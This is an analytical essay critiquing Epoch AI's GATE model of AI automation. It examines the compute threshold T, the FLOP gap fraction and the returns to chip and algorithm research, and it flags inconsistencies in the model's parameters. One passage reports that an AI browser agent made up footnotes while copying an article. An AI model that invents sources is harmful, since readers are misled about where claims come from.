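At the default $T$, the training run must grow by about 10 OOMs in the top right corner of the table and by 3.8 in the bottom left. At the middle growth rate, this would take 10.8 years and 4.1 years, respectively. Neither $\iota_{\max}$ nor $m$ is on Epoch AI's list of the four most important inputs, but $m$ alone can change the required training run by 3.75 OOMs, and the two together can change it by 6.25, compared with 8 for $T$.

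The evidence for the defaults comes from a 2023 review by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, also published by Epoch AI. Erdil and colleagues summarise it in *GATE*, reporting that most single techniques, such as drawing many answers and picking the best, can exchange only 1 or 2 OOMs of compute between training and running, but combinations can exchange more. For $\iota_{\max}$, they use 4 OOMs from running AI for longer, the middle of a range of 2 to 6 that varies by task. They add 1 OOM because developers often train models for longer than necessary to make them cheaper to run, and could reverse this. For $m$, they report that 1 to 2 OOMs of running replace about 1 OOM of training. The default of 2 gives the smallest reduction in that range, 2.5 OOMs, while a value of 1 would give 5.

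Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI reports that since those models came out in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If 6 points a year correspond to the middle growth rate of 0.93 OOMs, 14 points correspond to about 2.2 OOMs. But some of the recent gain probably comes from running models for longer, which GATE already includes in the 2.5 OOMs and caps, so it would be a mistake to divide 8.3 by 2.2 and expect full automation in under four years.

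A better trade-off is equivalent to a lower $T$, with two exceptions. First, a better trade-off brings the start and end of automation nearer by the same number of OOMs. Lowering $T$ by one OOM in the sandbox brings the start only 0.45 OOMs nearer, because the gap fraction stays at 0.55 and the gap itself shrinks. To match the better trade-off, a user would also have to raise the fraction to about 0.61. Second, running AI for longer costs money, so a high $\iota_{\max}$ can make full automation technically possible sooner while the last tasks remain too expensive to automate.

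### Where the default comes from

Epoch AI took $10^{36.5}$ from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose impact would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Most of her hypotheses use the formula

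$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central estimate is $10^{16}$ operations, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and her central estimate is $3\times10^{14}$. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of learning episodes a model with $P$ parameters needs, with $\alpha$ at about 0.8. $H$, the effective horizon, is the number of seconds of experience needed to get useful feedback on one episode.

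$H$ was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, while learning to run a research project might take months per episode. She considered values from one second to several years plausible. Because $H$ multiplies the other terms, raising it from one second to one year adds 7.5 OOMs, almost the full width of GATE's range for $T$.

Cotra gave each hypothesis a probability of being the cheapest one that works:

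| Hypothesis | Training a transformative model takes about as much computation as... | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network needs with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | a brain-sized network needs if it has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network needs with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
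| Long horizon | a brain-sized network needs with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | more than any of the above | 10% |

$10^{36.5}$ looks high for what Epoch AI calls a rough central estimate. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses together have 35% of the probability, and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%, so the middle of the distribution should be near the medium-horizon hypothesis. Cotra's medians for the three horizons run from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$, which suggests a centre around $10^{34.5}$ or $10^{35}$. This inference is rough because the distributions overlap. Tom Davidson's 2023 report uses a similar figure, $10^{36}$, but he also based it on Cotra's work, so it isn't independent support.

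The date of Cotra's estimate is a clearer problem. Her distribution assumes the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and she stresses that the distributions for later years should give more weight to lower amounts of compute. GATE measures effective compute relative to the start of 2025, four and a half years after her draft, but Epoch AI describes no adjustment for the progress in between. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every 16 months, as GATE assumes for 2025, the same requirement in GATE's units is 1.0 OOM lower, or $10^{35.5}$. With a doubling every 8 months, it is 2.0 OOMs lower, or $10^{34.5}$. At the middle growth rate, the correction brings full automation one to two years closer. If progress towards general ability was much slower than progress on benchmarks, say a doubling every 30 months, the correction is only half an OOM.

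The definition of $T$ calls for a correction in the other direction. Cotra said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a transformative model need not be fully general, whereas GATE's $T$ covers every economically useful task, including the last and hardest. $T$ should therefore be higher than Cotra's figure, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate by how much. The two corrections might cancel out, but only by coincidence. Until someone measures the second one, a sensitivity test should place $10^{34.5}$ and $10^{35.5}$ near the middle of its range, not at the extremes.

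### What the training runs of 2026 say about the requirement

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, ten times GATE's starting value. Even with a full year of algorithmic progress at 70%, it comes to $8.5\times10^{26}$ eFLOP, or 1.2 of the 8.3 OOMs. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them. Fivefold growth from early 2025 would have produced a run of about $10^{27}$ operations by November 2026.

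Much larger runs are already physically possible. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the $10^{15}$ operations per second that GATE assumes for an H100, the data centre could perform $3.5\times10^{28}$ operations in nine months. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, but a third of it would be enough for a run of about $10^{28.1}$ operations, the size at which further automation starts under GATE's default settings.

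Cotra argued that if the compute available in 2020 had been enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so already. She therefore ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ operations and gave less weight to those between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon hypothesis, and hardly affected the other hypotheses.

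The same argument works in GATE. With full use of longer running, a training run of $8.5\times10^{26}$ eFLOP has a capability of about $10^{29.4}$, and AI still can't do everything. Globaia reports that the evaluation organisation METR found in October 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. So $T$ is probably above $10^{29.4}$, or above $10^{30.4}$ if someone has secretly done a run ten times as large. But GATE's permitted range starts at $10^{33}$, so this lower bound rules out none of it.

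Recent capabilities don't give a useful upper limit on $T$ either. Even if AI in 2026 can already do clearly more than 10% of all tasks, a user can keep a very high $T$ by widening the gap. With $T$ at $10^{41}$ and a gap fraction of 0.8, automation starts with a training run of about $2\times10^{26}$ eFLOP, which Grok 4 has passed. Inferring $T$ from capabilities would require knowing how the share of automatable tasks rises with compute, and benchmark scores don't measure that share.

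METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI itself, mainly by helping researchers. If progress on tasks in general has sped up as much, effective compute is growing faster than in the middle column of the first table. The estimate of 2 times is for Anthropic alone, and including models from other laboratories lowers it to 1.4 times.

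### Objections to a single threshold

GATE assumes that enough effective compute makes any task automatable. Erdil and colleagues defend this assumption by citing scaling laws, which predict a model's performance well from simple quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. They also cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that computer vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual cortex. At the pace of Moore's law, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive around 2016. The match is striking, but it is one forecast about one ability, and people are more likely to remember forecasts that came true.

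Cotra's estimates assume that researchers have the necessary data and training environments, and GATE inherits this assumption. If AI needed a million hours of recorded surgery to learn to operate, a tenfold increase in compute would not replace those recordings. Erdil and colleagues accept that leaving out data could make the model's automation dates too early, especially for tasks that depend on physical experiments, and they suggest adding it as a separate input in a later version. They defend the current model by arguing that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better algorithms. This is a fair summary of the past, when developers could still find more text on the internet, but it is a weaker argument about tasks for which nobody has collected the data.

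GATE also does not model robots. Erdil and colleagues explain that doing so would take more computing and a lot of speculation, because there are no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or how robots would perform them. A user could raise $T$ to allow for robots, but this would also delay automation of the hardest mental tasks, and the planner could overcome the delay by buying more compute. The optional setting for the planner's beliefs is a better stand-in, since it can limit automation to, say, 80% of tasks. Full automation then never happens, so the results give no date for it. Epoch AI has found that the run-up looks similar as long as the limit is high enough.

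Some algorithmic progress may not bring full automation closer. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a large one, which greatly reduces the compute needed for the same ability but does little to create abilities that no model had before. GATE measures both kinds of progress in the same unit. The doubling times of 8 to 16 months measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, so they may overstate progress towards $T$. New architectures, by contrast, can make new tasks possible while saving little compute. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the thresholds could arrive earlier or later than GATE projects.

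Of the objections, data movement comes closest to setting a numerical limit. A large training run has to pass data constantly between and within chips, and some steps must wait for others to finish. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, studied these limits with David Schneider-Joseph in 2024. They found that the limits can severely restrict training runs beyond about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ physical operations. GATE's default requirement is $10^{34}$ effective operations. At the middle growth rate, algorithms would be about 100 times as good by the time of full automation, so the run would take $10^{32}$ physical operations, ten times the top of that range. Even with algorithms at their default ceiling, it would take $10^{30}$. If $T$ is $10^{33}$, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms reduces the run to $10^{28.5}$, near the bottom of the range. If $T$ is $10^{41}$, the run is more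 than 3 OOMs above the top of the range even with algorithms at the ceiling. GATE has no input for this limit, so its simulated training runs can exceed it.

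## The spread of task thresholds

$T$ marks the point at which the last task becomes automatable, and the FLOP gap determines how far below $T$ the first new tasks lie. If the gap is narrow, no new tasks become automatable for years and then all of them do in quick succession, whereas a wide gap makes automation start early and proceed gradually.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap, like much of GATE's automation step, comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson defines it as the difference in effective training compute between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that can readily perform all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adopt the AI within a year if they made this a priority. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly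 arbitrary starting point. A few one-off successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

His best guess for the gap was 4 OOMs, but anything from 1 to 8 seemed plausible to him. The evidence is indirect:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might cross the gap, which gives 5 OOMs.
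- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. By a very bold extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points. Davidson thought this would be enough to cross the gap, and that it would correspond to 1 or 2 OOMs of training compute.
- If easy tasks need feedback after seconds and hard ones after months, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.
- Companies often have to reorganise work before AI can take over part of a job. An AI that needs little reorganisation may be almost good enough to do the whole job, which suggests a narrower gap.

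A reviewer of Davidson's work objected, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, that some of this evidence, such as the compute gap between weak and strong Go programs, has little bearing on the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks in the economy. The reviewer argued that AI had passed the best humans in some fields before it could do anything useful in others, and accepted comparisons between brains, and between different kinds of AI task, only as lower bounds. On this view, Davidson should roughly take the largest of these bounds instead of averaging them, which would make the gap wider than 4 OOMs, and I.Q. extrapolations should count for little. The objection seems right, but the largest of several shaky estimates is also likely to have the largest upward error, so the objection doesn't justify a figure far above 5 OOMs.

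GATE's gap starts at 10% of all tasks, including physical ones. On GATE's straight line, a gap of 4 OOMs between 20% and 100% is equivalent to 4.5 OOMs between 10% and 100%. At the default $T$, this is a gap fraction of 0.42, near the bottom of the permitted range, so the sandbox can't represent the lower part of Davidson's range, from 1 to 3.8 OOMs.

Setting the gap as a fraction has the practical advantage that a low $T$ automatically comes with a narrow gap. In his simulations, Davidson drew $T$ and the gap at random with a moderate correlation, and some combinations implied that AI could already automate far more than it did. He redrew those, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs. A fraction also fits Davidson's central choices quite well. He paired requirements of $10^{33}$, $10^{36}$ and $10^{39}$ with gaps of 3, 4 and 6 OOMs. Measured from a training run of $3\times10^{24}$,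 a size he used as an example, these gaps are 35%, 35% and 41% of the distance to full automation.

### When automation starts and reaches half of tasks

Let $g$ be the gap fraction and $D$ the distance in OOMs from the largest training run of early 2025 to $T$, 10.8 by default. With full use of longer running, which contributes 2.5 OOMs, the training run must grow by

$$(1-g)D-2.5 \ \text{ for onset}, \qquad \left(1-\tfrac{5}{9}g\right)D-2.5 \ \text{ for half of tasks}, \qquad D-2.5 \ \text{ for all tasks.}$$

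The $\tfrac{5}{9}$ comes from the starting point, where AI can do 10% of tasks. When it can do half of all tasks, 50 of the original 90 percentage points remain.

| Gap fraction | Gap | Growth before onset | Growth before 50% | Growth before 100% | Tasks added per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.3 OOMs | 4.0 OOMs | 5.9 OOMs | 8.3 OOMs | 21% |
| 0.55 | 5.9 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs | 8.3 OOMs | 15% |
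| 0.8 | 8.6 OOMs | Already passed | 3.5 OOMs | 8.3 OOMs | 10% |

At 0.93 OOMs a year, the middle growth rate from the previous section, onset comes after 4.3 years with a fraction of 0.4 and after 2.5 years with 0.55. Half automation comes after 6.3, 5.4 and 3.8 years in the three rows, and full automation comes after 8.9 years in all three.

In a simulation, the planner increases training compute by about 2.3 orders of magnitude in the first year. That almost reaches onset at the default fraction but falls 1.7 orders of magnitude short at 40%, which helps explain why the growth surge came a year later when Fradkin lowered the fraction to 40%.

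With a fraction of 0.8, AI in early 2025 is already past onset, and GATE's equation implies that it can automate 13.5% of tasks instead of 10%. Any fraction above 0.77 also puts it past onset. Epoch AI didn't intend this. It justifies 0.8 with a case in which compute must grow by another 2 OOMs before AI can automate more tasks, but that calculation leaves out running AI for longer, which already supplies more than 2 OOMs.

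The default has the same problem. Epoch AI cites studies that predict substantial automation or exposure to AI over the next decade, and assumes that compute grows by 5 OOMs in a decade. This puts the threshold at $10^{30.5}$ and the fraction at about 0.55. But with longer running, the training run has to grow by only 2.4 OOMs. It would have to grow by 5 only if the fraction were 0.31, which is below the permitted minimum. Growth of 5 OOMs in a decade is also slow by recent standards, since it takes 5.4 years at the middle rate.

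Epoch AI sets the lower end of the range by supposing that 2 OOMs could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. Doubling this gives a gap of 4 OOMs, or roughly 0.4 of the distance. All three values are rough guesses, and Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for this input.

### Two defaults and two starting points

The *GATE* paper gives the default fraction as 0.52 in one place and 0.55 in another, while the documentation uses 0.55. The difference hardly matters, because using 0.52 instead of 0.55 raises the growth needed for onset by 0.3 OOMs and for half automation by 0.2 OOMs, a delay of four months or less at the middle rate.

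A second inconsistency has a larger effect. The formula for the gap fraction measures the gap from 20% automation, as Davidson did, but the automation function applies it from the starting share of 10%. A footnote in the paper can be read either way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a later model, also describes GATE's gap as running from 20% to 100%.

If the 5.9 OOMs start at 20% rather than 10%, the line must extend another 0.7 OOMs down to reach 10%. The training run then has to grow by 1.6 OOMs instead of 2.4 for automation to begin, and by 4.6 instead of 5.0 for half automation. This has the same effect as raising the fraction to 0.62. A user can tell which version the sandbox uses by checking how large the training run is when the automatable share starts to rise in a default run. It should be about $10^{28.1}$ eFLOP if the gap starts at 10%, and about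 $10^{27.3}$ eFLOP if it starts at 20%.

### How earlier automation affects the final date

The gap fraction affects the final date only through investment. A wider gap should bring that date forward, because earlier automation gives the planner more output to invest. Davidson found the same relationship in his own model, where, for a given $T$, a wider gap makes the transition slower but ends it sooner.

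The effect is probably weaker in GATE. In Davidson's model, AI systems do some of the research on chips and algorithms, and automation makes crossing the gap about 2.5 times faster. In GATE, money is the only input to research, so AI speeds up research by raising the output that pays for it.

The equations also allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Between onset and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can't do is

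$$1-f = 0.9\,\frac{\tau-x}{gD},$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of capability and $\tau$ that of $T$. For a given amount of compute, this share is twice as large with a fraction of 0.4 as with 0.8, once automation has begun in both cases. With free movement of workers, fixed capital and unlimited AI labour on every automatable task, halving the share left to people raises output by a factor of about 3.1. If spending on chips rises by the same factor, the world has at most 0.5 OOMs more chips, worth about six months of growth at the middle rate.

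More capital and faster research would increase the effect, while adjustment costs and the high cost of running AI on newly automatable tasks would reduce it. A shift of about a year across the range of the fraction seems plausible, compared with almost nine years across the range of $T$ at the middle growth rate. But this assumes that the planner invests the same share of output in both cases.

The planner may not do so. A household that expects to be rich sooner has less reason to save now, which counteracts the effect of higher output. With a narrow gap, each order of magnitude of training also automates more tasks, so the planner may invest more once automation has begun. In Fradkin's test, a lower fraction made full automation slightly later. This suggests that the output effect is stronger, but it was only one comparison.

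### Raising $T$ also widens the gap

Because the sandbox keeps the fraction fixed, raising $T$ also spreads out the thresholds of the other tasks. The next table compares three ways of raising $T$ by two orders of magnitude, to $10^{38.5}$.

| Setting | Fraction needed | Growth before onset | Growth before 50% | Growth before 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, $T=10^{36.5}$ | 0.55 | 2.4 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs | 8.3 OOMs |
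| $T=10^{38.5}$, same fraction | 0.55 | 3.3 OOMs | 6.4 OOMs | 10.3 OOMs |
| $T=10^{38.5}$, same gap in OOMs | 0.46 | 4.4 OOMs | 7.0 OOMs | 10.3 OOMs |
| $T=10^{38.5}$, same onset | 0.62 | 2.4 OOMs | 5.9 OOMs | 10.3 OOMs |

The right row depends on why the user raised $T$. If all the remaining tasks turn out to be harder than expected, the gap in OOMs should stay the same. If only the hardest tasks are harder than expected, perhaps because they need feedback over months, onset should stay the same. Keeping the fraction the same is a compromise, and it makes onset look less sensitive to $T$ than it would be if every threshold moved together.

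The permitted range of the fraction limits these tests, because a user can keep the gap at 5.9 OOMs only if $T$ is between about $10^{33.1}$ and $10^{40.6}$. The effect of the fraction also depends on $T$. Raising the fraction from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the onset threshold by 2.9 OOMs if $T$ is $10^{33}$, and by 6.1 OOMs if $T$ is $10^{41}$. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* warned about this problem in Davidson's sensitivity analysis, which varied each input while keeping the others at their defaults, and suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the other inputs.

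Changing the size of the largest early-2025 training run causes a similar problem. If a user raises it from $5\times10^{25}$ to $2\times10^{26}$, AI starts 0.6 OOMs closer to $T$. But the gap also shrinks, which raises the onset threshold by 0.3 OOMs even though no task has become harder.

### What AI could do by 2026

The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of July 2026 has a capability of about $10^{29.4}$ in GATE's terms, with full use of longer running. The automation function turns this into a share of tasks, which a user can compare with what AI can really do:

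| Gap fraction | $T=10^{33}$ | $T=10^{34.5}$ | $T=10^{36.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.65 | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 35% | 26% |

At the default settings, the share is still 10%, and it would be even if someone had secretly done a training run ten times as large.

These percentages are shares of all tasks, not just those that people are paid to do. The starting 10% represents tasks that computers had already taken over, and human work in early 2025 makes up the other 90%. If AI has since become able to do a tenth of that human work, GATE's share should be 19%. The default settings imply that AI can't yet do any paid task that it couldn't do in early 2025.

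Three kinds of evidence bear on the spread of task thresholds. Exposure studies estimate whether AI could help with a task, which is much easier than doing it alone. Capability tests measure whether AI can complete the task well enough, which is closest to GATE's automatable share. Usage data, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, measure adoption, so they omit work that AI could do but nobody gives it, and they include work where AI only assists a person.

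The best-known capability test is OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from jobs across the US economy, which hundreds of experts helped to build. In February 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Epoch AI attributes this to benchmarks needing clean, self-contained tasks that are easy to grade, while real work is messier.

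The small economic effects don't prove that GDPval overstates capability, because slow adoption could also explain them. An Epoch AI researcher tested capability more directly by giving AI agents three tasks from his own job. The first was the failed attempt to rebuild GATE's web page. For the second, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, he would still have preferred to start again. For the third, ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied the text of another article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

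One person judged these three tasks and spent no more than an hour on each. Newer models are also much more capable than the ones tested. But AI had already matched experts on GDPval when the tests took place, so the results are a good reason not to read a GDPval score as a share of the economy.

The same article contains a clue to the size of the gap. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. For visual computer use, this length is 40 to 100 times shorter than in METR's main results, but it doubles about twice a year in both cases, so computer use is 2.7 to 3.3 years behind. If capability grew at the middle rate, this lag corresponds to a gap of 2.5 to 3.1 OOMs between just two kinds of computer work. The gap across all tasks, including physical ones, should be wider, so a gap of only 1 or 2 OOMs is hard to defend.

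None of this gives a precise automatable share for late 2026, but a share of new paid tasks above zero is much easier to believe than exactly zero. At the default $T$, a positive share requires a gap fraction above 0.65, and the top of the range, 0.8, corresponds to 18% of the paid work of early 2025. A lower $T$ could also produce a positive share. If the gap is 4.5 OOMs, as Davidson's best guess implies, and automation has already passed onset, $T$ can be at most about $10^{33.9}$, or $10^{34.9}$ if there has been a secret run ten times as large. With $T$ at $10^{33.9}$, a gap of 4.5 OOMs gives a gap fraction of 0.55, which is GATE's default. Full automation would then require the training run to grow by 5.7 OOMs from early 2025, instead of 8.3.

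## Returns to hardware and software research

$T$ and the gap fraction set the amount of effective compute needed for automation. Research on chips and algorithms determines how much of it a dollar buys. Epoch AI counts the returns to both kinds of research among GATE's four most important inputs. Under the published equations, however, these returns have a small direct effect on the date of full automation, which depends more on how fast algorithms are already improving when the simulation starts.

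### The growth law

Written relative to the starting values, so that the constant $\theta$ drops out, the law that *GATE* gives for both hardware efficiency $H$ and software efficiency $S$ is

$$g = g_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-\phi}\left(\frac{I}{I_0}\right)^{\lambda}\left(1-\frac{G}{M}\right)$$

Here $X$ is either hardware or software efficiency, $g$ is its yearly growth rate, and $I$ is yearly research spending. The subscript 0 marks values at the start of 2025. $G$ is the gain in efficiency since then, and $M$ is the largest gain the ceiling allows, both in OOMs.

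The parameter $\phi$ represents ideas becoming harder to find. If it is 0.32, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by a fifth. The last factor, the ceiling term, halves the growth rate when efficiency is halfway to its ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude.

The default for $\lambda$, the exponent on money, is 0.14, the product of 0.4 and 0.35. The 0.4 comes from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues of the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. With this value, doubling research labour speeds up progress by only about a third, because researchers get in one another's way. The 0.35 is included because extra money partly raises prices instead of adding research labour. Epoch AI uses the same $\lambda$ for hardware, so its default for chip research also depends on the Stockfish estimate.

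At $\lambda = 0.14$, ten times the research spending multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4. Software growth goes from 70% to 97% a year, and hardware growth from 27.5% to 38%. Doubling either rate takes about 140 times the spending. Software research starts at 5 billion dollars a year, so doubling its growth rate would take 700 billion, or 0.6% of world output. Hardware research starts at 100 billion, so doubling its rate would take 14 trillion, or 13%. Even if the planner spent all of world output on software research, algorithms would improve by only about 280% in the first year.

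The ratio $\lambda/\phi$ describes the long run. Far from the ceiling, a permanent tenfold rise in the growth path of research spending eventually raises efficiency by $\lambda/\phi$ OOMs, and $\lambda$ affects how soon this happens. Suppose that software research spending rises tenfold and stays there, with returns of 1.25. If $\lambda$ is 1 instead of 0.14, the first-year gain is 0.9 OOMs instead of 0.3. After ten years, however, software has gained 1.9 OOMs in both cases, because a higher $\lambda$ with the same returns also means a higher $\phi$. (These figures, like the other multi-year figures in this section, come from applying the growth law in yearly steps, without running GATE.)

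### Better algorithms improve every chip

GATE's equation for effective compute shows why better algorithms help at once, while better chips help only as developers buy them:

$$\dot{C} = C\,\frac{\dot{S}}{S} - \delta_Q C + I_q H S$$

Software growth multiplies the whole stock $C$, while $H$ appears only in the last term, which covers new purchases.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity, loses 30 a year to wear and buys 30 to replace them. If the capacity that a dollar buys then doubles, the same spending buys 60 units a year. Without adjustment costs, capacity is 130 after one year, 151 after two and 166 after three, and it slowly approaches 200. Adjustment costs lengthen the delay, because GATE applies them to added capacity instead of the number of chips. In this example, they reduce the first year's purchase from 60 units to 43.

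The delay is shorter when computing capacity is growing fast. If capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, chips bought that year make up 72% of capacity at the end of the year.

### How much the ceilings allow

By default, hardware efficiency can rise by 5 OOMs, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations a year per dollar, and software efficiency can rise by 4. The combined 9 OOMs slightly exceed the 8.3 OOMs that the training run must grow by for full automation. Research doesn't have to provide all of that growth, because the planner can also gain up to 2.3 OOMs by moving existing compute into training, and can buy more chips.

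The lowest permitted ceilings allow only 3 OOMs from hardware and 1.7 from software. At GATE's default wear and adjustment costs, each dollar of yearly chip spending can sustain about $1.40 worth of chips. The table shows roughly when the ceilings would be a serious obstacle by giving the yearly chip spending needed to complete the final training run in one year if both efficiencies had reached them.

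| $T$ | Training run needed | Lowest ceilings | Default ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{36.5}$ | $10^{34}$ eFLOP | $140 billion | $7 million |
| $10^{41}$ | $10^{38.5}$ eFLOP | $4,400 trillion | $220 billion |

At the default $T$, full automation is affordable even under the lowest ceilings, since GATE starts with 200 billion dollars a year of chip spending. The ceilings can still delay it, because they slow progress long before efficiency reaches them. With $T$ at $10^{41}$, full automation under the lowest ceilings would cost 40 times today's world output, so it would require enormous economic growth or a training run lasting many years.

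The default hardware ceiling is probably an OOM too high. Epoch AI starts from an estimated physical limit of $5\times10^{15}$ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers and converts it to $3\times10^{14}$ for 16-bit numbers, the format behind the H100 speed that GATE uses as its starting point. But it then calculates the ceiling from the 4-bit figure. With the 16-bit figure, the ceiling is about $10^{22}$, which leaves 4 OOMs for hardware to improve.

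Epoch AI's most technical argument for the software ceiling uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke shows that fitting data smoothly requires at least as many parameters as the number of examples times the number of dimensions in the data. Epoch AI uses ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the number of examples, and concludes that a leading image model could have used 10 OOMs less training compute. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. Using that number instead of 1,000 throughout the calculation reduces the possible saving to 4.4 OOMs, close to the default ceiling. This agreement is weak support for the default, because a bound for one image benchmark provides little evidence about general AI.

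Epoch AI also extrapolates from past progress. Algorithms improved by about 4 orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, and Epoch AI considers another 4 orders of magnitude more likely than not. It calls the whole estimate highly speculative.

### Two sets of research defaults

The paper and the documentation both give $\lambda$ as 0.14, but they imply different values of $\phi$. The paper divides 0.4, the value of $\lambda$ for research labour, by the estimated returns of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, then combines the resulting $\phi$ with the lower $\lambda$ of 0.14 for money. The documentation lists 1.25 and 5.2 as the returns themselves, alongside a $\lambda$ of 0.14.

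| | Paper | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Software $\phi$ | 0.32 | 0.112 (implied) |
| Software returns, $\lambda/\phi$ | 0.44 (implied) | 1.25 |
| Software growth after a hundredfold gain | 8% a year | 21% a year |
| Hardware $\phi$ | 0.0769 | 0.027 (implied) |
| Hardware returns, $\lambda/\phi$ | 1.8 (implied) | 5.2 |
| Hardware growth after a hundredfold gain | 12% a year | 15% a year |

The growth rates assume constant spending and include the ceiling term, which alone halves software growth by that point. With the paper's $\phi$, the planner would have to spend about five million times the starting budget, or 240 times world output, to bring software growth back to 70%. With the documentation's $\phi$, it would have to spend about 5,600 times the starting budget, or a quarter of world output.

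Neither version is clearly a mistake. If the estimate of 1.25 measures the returns to research labour, the paper is right to divide 0.4 by it, and returns to money should be lower. For hardware, the documentation's version is better supported. Its 5.2 comes from Davidson, who compared growth in chip performance per dollar with growth in research inputs measured in real dollars, so the estimate should already include the price effect.

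Over ten years, the conflict between the paper's and the documentation's values of $\phi$ matters less than the growth rates suggest. At constant spending, software gains 1.3 orders of magnitude with the paper's value and 1.6 with the documentation's. At a hundred times that spending, it gains 1.8 and 2.3, respectively. For hardware, the difference at constant spending is only 0.04 orders of magnitude.

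There are other conflicts:

- The paper's table gives a software ceiling of $10^4$, as does the documentation, but the paper's text gives $10^5$.
- The paper's table gives a default software $\lambda$ of 0.0625 and a range of 0.14 to 1, so the default lies outside its own range. The text gives 0.14. Someone probably swapped the default and the lower limit, since the hardware table has them the other way round.
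- The paper's text puts initial software research at 10 billion dollars a year in a heading, but the calculation below it multiplies 50,000 researchers by 100,000 dollars and gets 5 billion. The table and the documentation also use 5 billion.

A report of a sensitivity test must therefore include the values used for $\lambda$, $\phi$, both ceilings and initial spending. If it gave only "returns of 1.25", a reader could not tell whether $\phi$ was 0.112 or 0.32.

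### Which research inputs matter over ten years

The next table shows how much software efficiency improves over ten years when one input changes. The default improvement, with the documentation's values and constant spending, is 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

| Input | Lower setting | Gain | Higher setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research | 0.5 | 1.4 OOMs | 3 | 1.8 OOMs |
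| Software ceiling | 50 | 1.3 OOMs | $10^8$ | 1.8 OOMs |
| Research spending | Unchanged | 1.6 OOMs | 100 times as high | 2.3 OOMs |
| Initial software growth | Doubling every 2 years | 1.2 OOMs | Doubling every 8 months | 2.6 OOMs |

Varying the returns across the whole range of estimates changes the result by 0.4 OOMs, or about five months of growth at the middle rate of 0.93 OOMs a year. Varying the initial growth rate changes it by 1.4 OOMs, or about a year and a half of growth at the same rate.

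The returns to hardware research matter even less. Raising them from the lowest estimate (4.3) to the highest (7.1) changes the ten-year gain by about 0.01 OOMs. Even after chips have become a thousand times as efficient, the higher estimate makes their efficiency grow only about 9% faster (for example, 10.9% a year instead of 10%).

This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's ranking, at least for the date of full automation. The returns may still affect how much the planner chooses to spend, and they matter more once efficiency has risen by many orders of magnitude. Changing $\lambda$ while holding $\phi$ fixed would also have a larger effect. But a user who varied the hardware returns in the sandbox and found a large shift in the date would need to check the investment curves, because the direct channel can't explain it.

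### Measured progress in algorithms

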